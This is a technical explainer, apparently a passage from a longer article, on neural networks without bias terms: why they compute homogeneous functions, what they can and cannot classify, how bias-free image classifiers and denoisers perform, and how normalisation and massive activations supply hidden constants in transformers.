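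The restriction also applies to classifiers, which only have to get the sign of their output right. With one hidden layer, f(x) − f(−x) equals Σ aₕ (wₕ · x), which is linear. Suppose opposite points always belong to opposite classes. If the network classifies both x and −x correctly, this difference has the correct sign at x, so a linear classifier would do just as well as the network.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a two-dimensional dataset they call the fan. A point's label depends only on its direction, opposite points have opposite labels, and no straight line separates the classes. They trained shallow and deep networks, with and without biases, until the loss stopped falling. The bias-free network with one hidden layer failed to classify the data.

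They also showed that on data with this symmetry, such a network starting from very small weights learns along the same path as a linear network but takes twice as long. In simulations, the rescaled weights of the two networks differed by less than 0.3%. Some theoretical results about bias-free ReLU networks may therefore be results about linear networks. One earlier analysis created the symmetry deliberately, by adding a point −x with the opposite label for every training point x. Zhang and colleagues warn that adding these points can make a network fail at a task it might otherwise have learned.

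### Discs and rings

A bias-free network cannot separate a disc centred on the origin from a ring around it, however deep the network is. If x lies in the disc and 2x in the ring, then f(2x) = 2f(x) has the same sign as f(x), so the network misclassifies one of the two points. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a second dataset, the circle, and both the shallow and the deep bias-free networks failed. A network with biases can enclose the disc, just as three neurons enclosed a triangle earlier.

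Moving the disc and ring away from the origin doesn't help, because any ray from the origin that crosses the disc also crosses the ring and so contains both classes. However, a bias-free network with one hidden layer and enough neurons can separate two clusters that lie at the same distance from the origin but in different directions, even when one cluster lies between two halves of the other.

### When removing the biases changes nothing

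*Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) proves that if a network computes a homogeneous function, setting all its biases to zero does not change that function, even if the biases are large. For example, the network max(0, max(0, x + 1) − 1) computes max(0, x) because its two biases cancel. Setting both to zero gives max(0, max(0, x)), which is the same function.

The result follows from how networks behave far from the origin. As t grows, f(tu)/t approaches the bias-free network's output at u. If f is homogeneous, f(tu)/t equals f(u) for every t, so the bias-free network's output at u is also f(u).

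The function has to be homogeneous everywhere, though, not just on the data. The network max(0, x + 1) − 1 computes x for every input above −1. Setting its biases to zero gives max(0, x), which differs from x for every negative input.

*A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (2026) removes biases in a different way that preserves what a network computes near the origin. A first-layer neuron with a negative bias is off near the origin, so the method removes it. A neuron with a positive bias b is on there and computes w · x + b. The method replaces it with two bias-free neurons, with weights w and −w, that together compute w · x, and moves the constant b into the next layer's biases. Repeating this layer by layer at most doubles the network's width. Applied to max(0, x + 1) − 1, the method gives x, which is exact for inputs down to −1 and increasingly wrong below that.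 Zeroing the biases gives max(0, x), which is wrong for every negative input but never by more than 1. The two methods agree when the network computes a homogeneous function.

A network with one hidden layer can't compute the median exactly, even with biases. If it could, the same network with its biases removed would also compute the median, which is impossible. Biases do help with approximation, because with them and enough neurons, one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, including the median, as closely as desired on any bounded set.

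Bias-free ReLU networks with two hidden layers can compute everything that deeper ones can. *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (2026) proves that two hidden layers can reproduce any ReLU network exactly. If the original network has no biases, its function is homogeneous, so the biases of the shallower copy can all be set to zero. The result disproves the conjecture that computing the maximum of n numbers takes about log₂ n hidden layers. Haase, Hertrich and Loho (2023), in *Lower Bounds on the Depth of Integral ReLU Neural Networks*, had proved the conjecture for networks whose weights are all integers. For example, a network with two hidden layers needs some non-integer weights to compute max(0, x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄).

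### Relative and absolute thresholds

A bias-free network with a single input between 0 and 1 can compute only multiples of that input. *A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations* (2019) concludes that networks initialised with zero biases have to change them during training "for basically all interesting target functions". This is fair for functions of one number but too broad for functions of several, because a bias-free network can compare its inputs with one another.

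Consider the logical operation AND for inputs of 0 and 1. A bias-free network can compute it as min(x, y) = x − max(0, x − y). A single neuron with a bias can compute it as max(0, x + y − 1). The two agree on inputs of 0 and 1 but not on others:

| Input (x, y) | min(x, y) | max(0, x + y − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| (3, 0) | 0 | 2 |

The bias-free version compares x with y, so it works at any scale. The neuron with the bias compares x + y with a fixed 1, so it outputs nothing when both inputs are at half strength, and it responds to a single strong input. A fixed threshold is still useful for filtering out weak signals whatever else is present, as the bias in the toy model of superposition does.

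A bias-free network can apply a relative threshold such as "x is above y" by computing max(0, x − y), which is positive exactly when x is above y. An absolute threshold such as "x is above 1" requires a constant. Computing "not x" also requires one, because the output should be 1 when x is 0, but a bias-free network outputs 0 when all its inputs are 0. The network can compute "y and not x" without a constant, since max(0, y − x) gives the right answer when x and y are each 0 or 1.

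A bias-free network can compute any logical function of several 0-or-1 inputs that is 0 when every input is 0. If at least one input is 1, the maximum of the inputs is 1, so the network can compute that maximum first and use it in place of the constant input from the lifting construction. The network cannot compute negation by itself, but only because negation outputs 1 when its input is 0.

### Inputs of fixed length

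If every input has the same length, homogeneity doesn't restrict the function's values on those inputs. No two inputs lie on the same ray, so the output for one doesn't determine the output for another. Any continuous function g on the unit sphere extends to a homogeneous function on the whole space, f(x) = ‖x‖ g(x/‖x‖).

A deep bias-free network can approximate any such g by computing a nearly constant value from its input and using it in place of a bias. In the plane, it can add up the absolute values of the input's components along four lines through the origin, at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. On the unit circle the total lies between 2.41 and 2.61, so dividing by 2.51 gives a value within about 4% of 1. This takes eight ReLU neurons, because |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z). More lines bring the value closer to 1, and the same method works in higher dimensions.

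The rest of the argument has three steps:

1. Choose a network with biases and one hidden layer that approximates g closely on the sphere.
2. Put a new layer before it, which computes the near-constant and also passes the input along unchanged.
3. Replace each bias b with a weight of b on the near-constant. (The output bias needs an extra neuron to carry the near-constant forward.)

The resulting network has two hidden layers and no biases, and its error shrinks towards the original network's as the near-constant approaches 1.

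A single hidden layer still cannot approximate every continuous function on the sphere, because its function is always linear plus even. If f is within ε of an odd function g everywhere on the sphere, then its linear part, (f(x) − f(−x))/2, is also within ε of g. The median of three coordinates is odd and equals 0 at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the linear part of any f within ε of it is at most ε in size at each of these points. The linear part is then at most √3 ε at (1, 1, 1)/√3, where the median is about 0.577. So 0.577 is at most √3 ε + ε, which means the error ε is at least 0.21 however wide the layer is.

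Dividing every point by its length would put the disc and the ring on the same circle, and then no network could tell them apart, with or without biases. The result about fixed lengths applies when direction contains all the information the task needs, or when another coordinate preserves the information about length.

### Homogeneity in the weights

Papers about training often use "homogeneous" in a different sense. In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019), a network is homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters θ by any positive c multiplies its output by cᴸ for a fixed input. Fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without biases have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. If such a network has three layers, doubling the input doubles the output, but doubling the weights multiplies the output by eight.

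A network can be homogeneous in its parameters without being homogeneous in its input, and vice versa. The network v max(0, w · x + b) is homogeneous of order 2 in its parameters v, w and b, but the bias stops it from being homogeneous in x. The network x + W₂ ReLU(W₁x), where a skip connection adds the input to the output, is homogeneous in x but not in its weights, because rescaling the weights leaves the x term unchanged.

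Once a network that is homogeneous in its weights classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all the weights by a factor above 1 lowers the usual classification losses, such as cross-entropy, so no finite setting of the weights is optimal. Lyu and Li prove that the norm of the weights grows without limit, in proportion to (log t)^(1/L) for training time t. This growth does not determine whether the direction θ/‖θ‖ converges.

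Their main result concerns the normalised margin, which is the smallest margin by which the network classifies any training example correctly, divided by ‖θ‖ᴸ. A smoothed version of it never falls late in training. Any direction the weights approach repeatedly satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions for maximising the margin, though it need not be the best direction overall. The proof applies Euler's theorem to the weights instead of the input, so the dot product of the weights and the output's gradient with respect to them is L times the output.

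Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, prove that the direction converges. Homogeneity alone doesn't guarantee this, since Lyu and Li had constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which the direction circles for ever. Ji and Telgarsky rule out such cases with a technical condition that common types of layer meet. Their theorem applies to gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, and excludes networks with biases or skip connections. In their experiments on the image dataset CIFAR, the normalised margins also converged for DenseNet, which has both. Lyu and Li saw the normalised margin keep rising in a convolutional network with biases.

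Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022) later extended the theory to networks with biases in *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*. They let different parameters scale at different rates. In a network with one hidden layer, for example, multiplying the output bias by c and every other parameter by √c multiplies the output by c. They find that training limits the size of only the highest-rate parameters, which in a standard fully connected network are just the last layer's biases. Their theorem assumes that the suitably normalised parameters converge and that the data can't be classified without the highest-rate parameters. They conjecture that training discards these parameters when classification doesn't require them.

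*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves convergence instead of assuming it. The proof requires the loss to become small enough and the network to be nearly homogeneous in its weights, meaning that its departure from Euler's identity grows more slowly than its output. The result covers skip connections and many activation functions that aren't homogeneous. A one-hidden-layer network with biases is also nearly homogeneous, since only the output bias departs from order 2.

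For large weights, such a network behaves like an exactly homogeneous one, which Cai and colleagues call its homogenisation. In a deep ReLU network, the first layer's biases keep their full effect in this limit, while the later ones drop out. This is because multiplying every parameter by r multiplies both the weighted inputs and the biases in the first layer by r, but in the second layer it multiplies the weighted inputs by r² and the biases only by r. The network approaches the limit very slowly during training. In a three-layer network, the parameter norm grows roughly as the cube root of log t, where t is the training time, so doubling the norm requires multiplying log t by eight.

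### Weight directions and feature directions

These theorems and the linear representation hypothesis concern directions in different spaces, so the theorems aren't evidence for the hypothesis. The theorems describe a single vector that lists every parameter of the network, and whose direction converges during training. The hypothesis concerns many vectors in activation space and how they combine across different inputs to a trained network. If the direction of the parameter vector converges, so does the function the network computes, apart from its overall scale, but this doesn't determine how the network represents features. For example, a network that arranges the days of the week in a circle can also converge in direction.

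A network whose parameters converge in direction can still have regions that are not cones. If training multiplies a neuron's weights of (3, 4) and bias of −10 by the same growing factor, the direction of its parameter vector and its boundary stay the same, so rescaling an input can still turn the neuron on or off.

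## How bias-free image networks perform

Image classifiers lose little accuracy when they are retrained without bias terms, at least in older architectures. Bias-free denoising networks do about as well as ordinary ones at the noise levels in their training data, and much better at higher levels.

### Classifying images

For *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Robin Hesse and two colleagues trained three architectures, each with and without biases, on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of test images whose correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

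| Network | With biases | Without biases | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 3% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 2% |
| ResNet-50 variant | 92.56% | 91.12% | 19% |

The ResNet-50 variant loses less than 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, but the original network makes so few errors that this is a 19% increase in errors. All three architectures date from 2012 to 2015, and the paper gives one figure per network, so these results are weak evidence about current classifiers.

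The small losses surprised the researchers. They guessed that a bias-free network compensates by learning "some kind of layer averaging strategy", but they didn't test this. The strategy could work if the average of many activations varies little from image to image, because the network could then use that average in place of a constant, as in the earlier construction for inputs of fixed length.

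They also removed the biases from a network that predicts from medical records whether a person will be alive ten years later, and its performance hardly changed. This is weak evidence that networks don't need biases, because the records use one-hot encoding, which turns an attribute with several possible values into several inputs, one of them 1 and the rest 0. If every value has its own input, those inputs add up to 1 for every person, which gives the network a constant it can use as a bias.

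Another test measured accuracy on ImageNet test images multiplied by factors below 1, which lowers their contrast. The bias-free AlexNet's accuracy stayed the same, as it must for a homogeneous network. The ordinary AlexNet's accuracy fell sharply, which means its biases are large enough to change many of its predictions at low contrast.

This test lowers an image's contrast rather than dimming it. The usual preprocessing subtracts an average pixel value and divides by a standard deviation. If these are 0.5 and 0.25, a pixel of 0.8 becomes 1.2, and halving the preprocessed value gives 0.6. Halving the original pixel instead gives 0.4, which preprocessing turns into −0.4. Dimming therefore shifts the network's input as well as shrinking it, and removing the biases doesn't protect a network against shifts.

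In the hardest test in *Normalize Filters! Classical Wisdom for Deep Vision*, Perez and Yu (2025) multiplied each ImageNet image by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3 and added a random constant in the same range. Top-1 accuracy, which counts only the highest-scoring class, fell from 73.3% to 2.1% for an ordinary ResNet-34 and from 79.3% to 1.1% for a vision transformer with 304 million parameters.

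Their remedy changes the convolutional filters, the small sets of weights that a network slides across an image. They rescale each filter's positive weights to add up to 1 and its negative weights to add up to −1, so that adding a constant to the image doesn't change the filter's output. A ResNet-34 with these filters fell only from 73.2% to 67.0%. It kept its learned offsets, so a network can resist brightness shifts without having its biases removed. Removing the biases alone wouldn't have had the same effect, because the output of a bias-free filter whose weights add up to 0.5 still rises by 0.5 for each unit of added brightness.

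### Denoising and the net bias

A denoising network takes a noisy image y = x + n, where x is the clean image and n is random noise, and estimates x. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of n, for pixel values from 0 to 255. A blind denoiser doesn't receive σ as an input. The usual measure of quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB). Each 10 dB increase reduces the mean squared error to a tenth of its previous value. An image with noise of σ = 25 has a PSNR of about 20 dB before denoising.

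Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and Interpretable Blind Image Denoising via Bias-Free Convolutional Neural Networks*, wrote the affine map that a ReLU denoiser applies in the region of an input y as

f(y) = A_y y + b_y

Here A_y is the Jacobian and b_y is the net bias. The network removes y − f(y) = (I − A_y)y − b_y from its input, which in a good denoiser is close to the noise. They measured the average size of the removed part and of the net bias at a range of noise levels.

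Their main example was DnCNN, a network with 20 convolutional layers. When they trained it on noise up to σ = 100, the net bias stayed small. When they trained it only up to 55 or 30, the net bias was small within the training range but grew rapidly beyond it, where the network also removed much less noise than was present. Three other architectures behaved the same way.

Unfamiliar inputs might cause both the net bias and the failure, so Mohan and colleagues tested whether the bias was responsible by retraining all four architectures without biases. They also removed the learned offsets that batch normalisation ordinarily adds after rescaling each channel using statistics from a batch of training images. The bias-free networks matched the ordinary ones inside the training range and kept working outside it. A bias-free DnCNN trained on noise up to σ = 10 still denoised well at σ = 90, where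 the ordinary version left most of the noise.

### Why rescaling helps a denoiser

Mohan and colleagues argued that homogeneity suits denoising because "a rescaled image is still an image". A dimmer copy of a plausible clean image is also plausible, so a denoiser should treat the two alike. They conceded that their results did not fully explain why the bias-free networks generalise so well.

Herbreteau, Moebel and Kervrann (2023), in *Normalization-Equivariant Neural Networks with Application to Image Denoising*, gave a fuller explanation. Suppose a homogeneous network has trained on noise n with σ = 10 and then receives noise nine times as strong. Its output is

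f(x + 9n) = 9 f(x/9 + n)

The network in effect removes noise of the familiar strength from an image with one ninth of the contrast. Dividing by 9 doesn't change the signal-to-noise ratio, so the task is no easier. But photographs contain many low-contrast patches, such as sky and walls, so x/9 resembles patches the network saw in training.

An ordinary network can use the same trick if someone rescales the image by hand. Herbreteau and colleagues took a network with biases, trained at σ = 25, and gave it an image with three times as much noise. The output had a PSNR of 12.3 dB, barely above the noisy image's 10.6 dB. When they divided the input by 3 and multiplied the output by 3, the PSNR rose to 25.3 dB. The network could therefore denoise this image, but its biases made it work at only one scale. Rescaling by hand requires knowing the factor, whereas a homogeneous network gives the same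 result at any scale.

A homogeneous network can still adapt to the noise level, because adding noise to an image changes its direction and so can change the Jacobian. Each row of A_y contains the weights that produce one output pixel from the input pixels. Mohan and colleagues found that as the noise increased, these weights averaged over wider areas while still following the edges of objects.

They also found that A_y acts roughly as a projection onto a subspace that contains almost all of the clean image. The dimension of this subspace was proportional to 1/σ, so doubling σ roughly doubled the mean squared error instead of quadrupling it. The directions that span the subspace look like parts of the image, but they change from one image to the next, so they are not the fixed feature directions that the linear representation hypothesis requires.

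### The cost of removing biases

Bias-free denoisers can be slightly worse at the noise level they trained on. Saied and Fleuret (2026), in *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising*, compared blind networks of the DnCNN family, each trained and tested at a single noise level. These are the results on a standard set of 12 images:

| Noise level σ | Ordinary | Bias-free |
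|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.92 dB | 34.41 dB |
| 25 | 30.50 dB | 30.42 dB |
| 50 | 27.17 dB | 27.19 dB |

The gap at σ = 10 amounts to about 12% more squared error. The bias-free version also lacks batch normalisation, so the missing biases may not account for the whole gap.

Herbreteau and colleagues found that bias-free networks performed almost as well as networks with biases, with differences of at most 0.05 dB. However, the networks in that comparison were non-blind. They received the noise level as an extra input channel in which every pixel equals σ. Weights on that channel act as biases proportional to the noise level, so the "bias-free" networks still had biases in effect.

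A larger problem appears when the test noise is weaker than the training noise. Herbreteau and colleagues trained a bias-free network at σ = 25 and gave it an image with σ = 5. The noisy image had a PSNR of 34.2 dB and the output 30.6 dB, so the network made the image worse. This happens because, by the rescaling argument, the network in effect receives an image with five times the usual contrast and pixel values up to 1,275, unlike anything in its training data.

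Homogeneity also doesn't help with changes that rescaling can't undo. Mohan and colleagues trained networks to remove blur and noise together. The bias-free ones generalised to new noise levels at a fixed amount of blur, but not to new amounts of blur. This makes sense, because multiplying an image by a constant doesn't change how far the blur spreads.

### Unfamiliar kinds of noise

A plain homogeneous network can also handle types of noise missing from its training data better than more elaborate networks do. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Towards Robust Image Denoising with Scale Equivariance*, trained a simple network of convolutions and ReLUs on Gaussian noise up to σ = 20. On Gaussian noise at σ = 20, it reached 32.85 dB, just below the 32.99 dB of Xformer, the best of eight more elaborate networks. On a mixture of two noise types it wasn't trained on, it reached 21.67 dB and beat all eight,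 while Xformer fell to 17.89 dB.

Homogeneity lets them factor out only a single number for the entire image, but their explanation factors out a whole map of noise levels, because the level of the unfamiliar noise differs from pixel to pixel. For a convolutional network, the argument holds approximately where the noise level is nearly constant across the area that determines each output pixel.

Their other experiments also suggest that homogeneity isn't the only property that affects performance. They built a more advanced homogeneous network, which scored 24.23 dB on the mixed noise in another set of images. They then replaced its normalisation with LayerNorm, which divides each activation vector by its standard deviation and so discards its scale. The score fell to 21.88 dB with LayerNorm and ReLU, but only to 23.07 dB with LayerNorm and GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that isn't homogeneous.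 If only homogeneity mattered, replacing ReLU with GELU shouldn't have helped.

### When absolute level matters

Even in photography, rescaling an image affects noise differently from changing the light. Light arrives as separate photons, which produce noise that grows with the square root of the brightness. Halving a photograph's pixel values halves its noise, but taking it in half the light would reduce the noise by only about 30%. An image's absolute brightness therefore gives some information about how much noise to expect.

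In other tasks the level is the main thing to measure. Pixel values in a CT scan represent tissue density on a fixed scale, so halving them can make bone look like softer tissue. A thermal camera used to screen for fever has to compare skin temperature with a fixed threshold. A homogeneous classifier can make this comparison only if the image contains a reference, such as an object of known temperature.

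### A modern bias-free denoiser

Markou (2026), in *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser*, describes BF-ConvUNext, a network with 0.82 million parameters. It uses blocks from ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design that normally includes biases, LayerNorm and GELU. Keeping the network homogeneous required several changes:

- No convolution has a bias.
- LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.1 instead of setting them to zero, replaces GELU.
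- A form of batch normalisation that subtracts no mean and adds no offset replaces LayerNorm. After training it divides by a fixed number, so it is linear.

During training, the normalisation still uses the statistics of the current batch, so the network becomes homogeneous only once training ends.

Markou checked this by measuring the homogeneity error, ‖D(αy) − αD(y)‖ / ‖αD(y)‖, where D is the denoiser and α is the scaling factor. It is zero for an exactly homogeneous network. For BF-ConvUNext it was exactly zero when α was a power of two, which computers can multiply by without rounding, and below 0.0001 for other factors such as 0.3 and 3.7. A single LayerNorm raised the error to about 0.9. A network whose output did not depend on the scale of its input would have an error of 0.875 at α = 8.

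The network was trained on noise up to about σ = 64. It reached 28.9 dB at σ = 65, 22.8 dB at σ = 150 (2.3 times the training maximum) and 20.0 dB at σ = 200 (3.1 times), with no sudden collapse.

These multiples overstate how far the network had to generalise. Markou clips every noisy pixel to the range from black to white before passing it to the network, which removes much of the strongest noise. At the nominal level of σ = 200, the clipped images have a PSNR of 7.4 dB, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 109. Clipping also uses fixed thresholds, so clipping followed by the network isn't homogeneous, even though the network itself is.

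Markou tested one trained network and did not compare it with a version that had biases. The results are consistent with the earlier finding that bias-free denoisers generalise to stronger noise, but they don't establish that leaving out the biases was responsible.

### Generating images

Diffusion models generate images by repeatedly denoising random noise, so their denoisers must work at many noise levels. The method relies on a classical identity for the denoiser f with the lowest possible mean squared error: f(y) − y equals σ² times the gradient of log p(y), where p(y) is the probability density of noisy images. Each denoising step therefore moves the image towards more probable ones.

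Markou used BF-ConvUNext in this way, without retraining, to generate images and fill in missing parts of existing ones, following a procedure that Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli published in 2021. The identity holds only approximately for a trained network. If f(y) − y were exactly the gradient of some function, the Jacobian would be symmetric. Mohan and colleagues found roughly symmetric Jacobians in their bias-free networks, but in BF-ConvUNext the difference between the Jacobian and its transpose was 93% as large as the Jacobian. Some mathematical guarantees for related methods therefore don't apply to BF-ConvUNext, although the generation procedure doesn't depend on them.

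### Scaling and brightness shifts together

Herbreteau and colleagues designed networks that respect brightness shifts as well as scaling, so that f(λy + μ) = λf(y) + μ for every positive λ and every constant μ. They had to replace the ReLU, because the only activation function of a single number with this property is the identity. If φ has the property, setting y = 0 gives φ(μ) = λφ(0) + μ for every positive λ, so φ(0) = 0 and φ(μ) = μ. They instead sorted activations in pairs, which is nonlinear and has the property, and made the weights of each filter add up to 1.

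Being able to shift values by a constant helps the new network with weak noise. If a high-contrast patch has values that are too large, shifting them back into the usual range may make the patch resemble the training data again. The new network reached 36.7 dB on the σ = 5 image that the bias-free network had made worse.

Saied and Fleuret obtained the same property without changing the network's layers. Their wrapper subtracts the image's mean, divides by its standard deviation, applies any network g, and then reverses the first two steps:

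f(y) = std(y) × g((y − mean(y)) / std(y)) + mean(y)

They proved that every function with the property can be written using this wrapper. The wrapper added no measurable running time on a graphics processor, while the redesigned layers took about 1.6 times as long.

They also explained why training on weak noise carries over to strong noise better than the reverse. After normalisation, the difficulty of a patch depends mainly on its contrast relative to the noise. At low noise, patches range from nearly flat ones, which are hard, to textured ones, which are easy, while at high noise almost all patches are hard. The typical range of difficulty in training at σ = 10 covered 88% of patches at σ = 50, but the typical range at σ = 50 covered only 19% of patches at σ = 10.

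The wrapper is also useful for generation. Saied and Fleuret trained a denoiser at σ = 10 and used it to fill in missing pixels, starting from noise about 25 times as strong. The denoiser reached 23.87 dB with the wrapper and 6.08 dB without it. *Normalization-equivariant Diffusion Models* (2025) encourages the same property through the training loss instead, to train diffusion models without clean images.

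The wrapped network is homogeneous even if the network inside the wrapper has biases, attention and LayerNorm. The wrapper divides out the image's scale before the inner neurons receive their input, so rescaling the image never changes which of them are on.

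## Normalisation and hidden constants in transformers

Bias parameters alone don't determine whether scale matters in a transformer. Normalisation makes each block's output independent of the length of its input vector, even if the block's neurons have biases. Models without bias parameters can still get constants from several other sources.

### A biased neuron after normalisation

Saied and Fleuret's wrapper divides an image by its standard deviation before passing it to a network. Transformers do something similar before each attention or MLP block, where a normalisation layer rescales each token's vector from the residual stream to a standard length.

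The simpler kind, RMSNorm, divides a vector x with d entries by the root mean square of its entries, ‖x‖/√d. The result, √d x/‖x‖, always has length √d. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) proposed it as an alternative to LayerNorm that needs less computation. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the entries from each entry. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) shows that this subtraction projects the vector onto the hyperplane perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1), and that the division then scales it to length √d. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, and the Llama models use RMSNorm.

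Both kinds are scale-invariant, because doubling x also doubles the number that divides it. Zhang and Sennrich point out that batch normalisation, by contrast, cancels a rescaling of the whole dataset but not of a single example.

Now take a neuron with weights w and bias b that receives the output of an RMSNorm. It is on when

w · (√d x/‖x‖) + b > 0

Since w · x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and x, the length of x cancels, and the condition becomes

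cos θ > −b / (‖w‖√d)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on x. If b is negative, the neuron is on inside a circular cone around w. If b is positive, it is on outside a circular cone around −w. If b is zero, the boundary is the usual hyperplane through the origin. If |b| is larger than ‖w‖√d, the neuron is either always on or always off.

For example, GPT-2 small has d = 768, so √d is about 27.7. If ‖w‖ = 1 and b = −2, the cosine has to exceed 2/27.7 = 0.072, which corresponds to an angle of about 86 degrees. Without a bias, the threshold would be 90 degrees. The small difference matters because almost all directions in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to w. The cosine for a random direction has a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.036, so the threshold is two standard deviations above the mean. About 2% of random directions pass it, compared with half when there is no bias. The activations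 of a trained model are not random directions, so the real share may be quite different.

The direction of x alone determines whether each neuron in the layer is on or off, so each region is a cone even though the neurons have biases. In terms of the lifting trick, normalisation fixes the ratio between the constant input and the length of the vector.

Unlike the cones of a bias-free ReLU network, these cones have curved boundaries and needn't be convex, since the space outside a circular cone is not convex. The layer also isn't affine in x within a region, because it divides by ‖x‖, though it is affine in the normalised vector.

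In two dimensions, the neuron with weights (3, 4) has ‖w‖√d = 5√2, or about 7.07. With a bias of −10, it never turns on after RMSNorm. With a bias of −5, the cosine threshold is about 0.707, so the neuron is on for inputs within 45 degrees of (3, 4). It is on at both (1, 1) and (100, 100), and off at both (1, 0) and (100, 0).

The invariance isn't quite exact, because both formulas add a small constant ε, typically 0.00001, to the variance or the mean square to avoid dividing by zero. Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, shows that LayerNorm's rescaled vectors therefore lie slightly inside the sphere. If the entries of x have a standard deviation of 1, the rescaled vector is 0.0005% too short. The shortfall is about 5% at a standard deviation of 0.01 and about 70% at 0.001, so the regions stop being cones very close to the origin.

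### Updates of a fixed size

Normalisation applies only to the copy of the vector that a block receives. The original continues along the residual stream at its full length, and the block adds its output to it. Ignoring the influence of other tokens, the result is

x + g(x/‖x‖)

where g stands for everything the block does after removing the length. If x doubles, the update g stays the same. The whole operation is therefore not scale-invariant, because the original x is still there. It isn't homogeneous either, because that would require the update to double as well. Saied and Fleuret's wrapper is homogeneous because it multiplies its output by the standard deviation at the end, and transformer blocks leave out that last step.

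Suppose a block adds the update (0, 1) to every input in the direction (1, 0). The input (1, 0) becomes (1, 1), a turn of 45 degrees. The input (10, 0) becomes (10, 1), a turn of only 5.7 degrees.

The next block can distinguish these two results without any biases. A neuron with weights (−1, 2) has a positive weighted input for (1, 1), since −1 + 2 = 1, and a negative one for (10, 1), since −10 + 2 = −8. RMSNorm changes the size of these numbers but not their signs. For an original input of (t, 0), the neuron is on when −t + 2 is positive, or t is below 2, so the first block's update acts as a bias of 2.

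Each block's regions are therefore cones in the space of its own input, but they need not be cones in that of the residual stream one or more blocks earlier, whether or not the model has bias parameters.

The effect matters because the length of residual-stream vectors changes a lot through a model. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, it grows by about 4.5% per layer through most of the network, or roughly fivefold between layers 5 and 41. Many other models show similar growth, though in some the length falls in places. An update of length 1 at right angles to a vector of length 10 turns it by 5.7 degrees, but the same update turns a vector of length 50 by only 1.1 degrees. Larger updates from later blocks in GPT-2 XL offset this, growing at about the same rate as the stream.

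One hypothesis for the growth is that a block can write something larger on top of old information more easily than it can delete that information. To cancel a component, the block would have to subtract exactly the right amount, but it receives only the normalised vector, from which the component's original size can't be recovered.

### Constants without bias parameters

The most obvious hidden constant is LayerNorm's learned offset β. Let n be the normalised vector after the gains are applied. A neuron with weights w and bias b that receives n + β has the pre-activation w · n + w · β + b. The term w · β is the same for every input, so it acts as a bias even without b.

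Riechers describes how the learned gains stretch the sphere of normalised vectors into an ellipsoid, which the offset then shifts. RMSNorm has no offset, and *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that RMSNorm's outputs lie on an ellipsoid centred on the origin.

RMSNorm gives a bias-free network inputs of fixed length, from which it can easily compute a nearly constant value. This happens almost automatically in a wide layer, because ReLU outputs are never negative and so their average is above zero.

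If a neuron has weights of length 1 and receives normalised vectors in random directions, its output averages 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.58, so it is far from constant. But GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP block. If their weights were also random, the sum of their outputs would average about 1,230 with a standard deviation of about 32, less than 3% of the average. The block's output matrix could add that sum to the residual stream in a fixed direction, giving later blocks a near-constant vector.

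The average activation in a trained model is often far from zero. In GPT-2 small, even the embeddings (the token vectors that enter the first block) share a large common component. Some methods therefore subtract the mean before probing or steering a model.

The first token of a text is another source of constants. In a language model, each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token's activations don't depend on the rest of the text. Many models start every text with the same special token, whose activations are then identical in every input. Every later token can attend to it, so any attention head can use its activations as constants.

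### Massive activations

Models also use ordinary first tokens to produce constants. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few activations in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. They count an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude.

Llama 2 7B has at most four massive activations in a text. They occur in two fixed coordinates of the residual stream, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Across 100 texts, the largest two averaged 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of 141 and 83. The median activation has a magnitude of about 0.2.

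To find out what they do, the researchers changed them at the layer where they first appear. The table gives perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on WikiText and average accuracy on five question-answering tests.

| Massive activations | Llama 2 7B perplexity | Llama 2 7B accuracy | Llama 2 13B perplexity | Llama 2 13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
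| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their averages | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero did not hurt performance. The models depend heavily on the massive activations but not on their variation between texts, so these activations behave like biases.

Normalisation turns these large numbers into a bias. The residual stream of Llama 2 7B has 4,096 dimensions, so RMSNorm rescales every vector to a length of 64 before applying its gains. A vector with entries of 2,557 and −1,507 has a length of about 2,970, nearly all of it from those two coordinates. Rescaling turns them into 55 and −32 and shrinks a typical entry of 0.2 to 0.004, so the result is practically the same vector whatever the token was.

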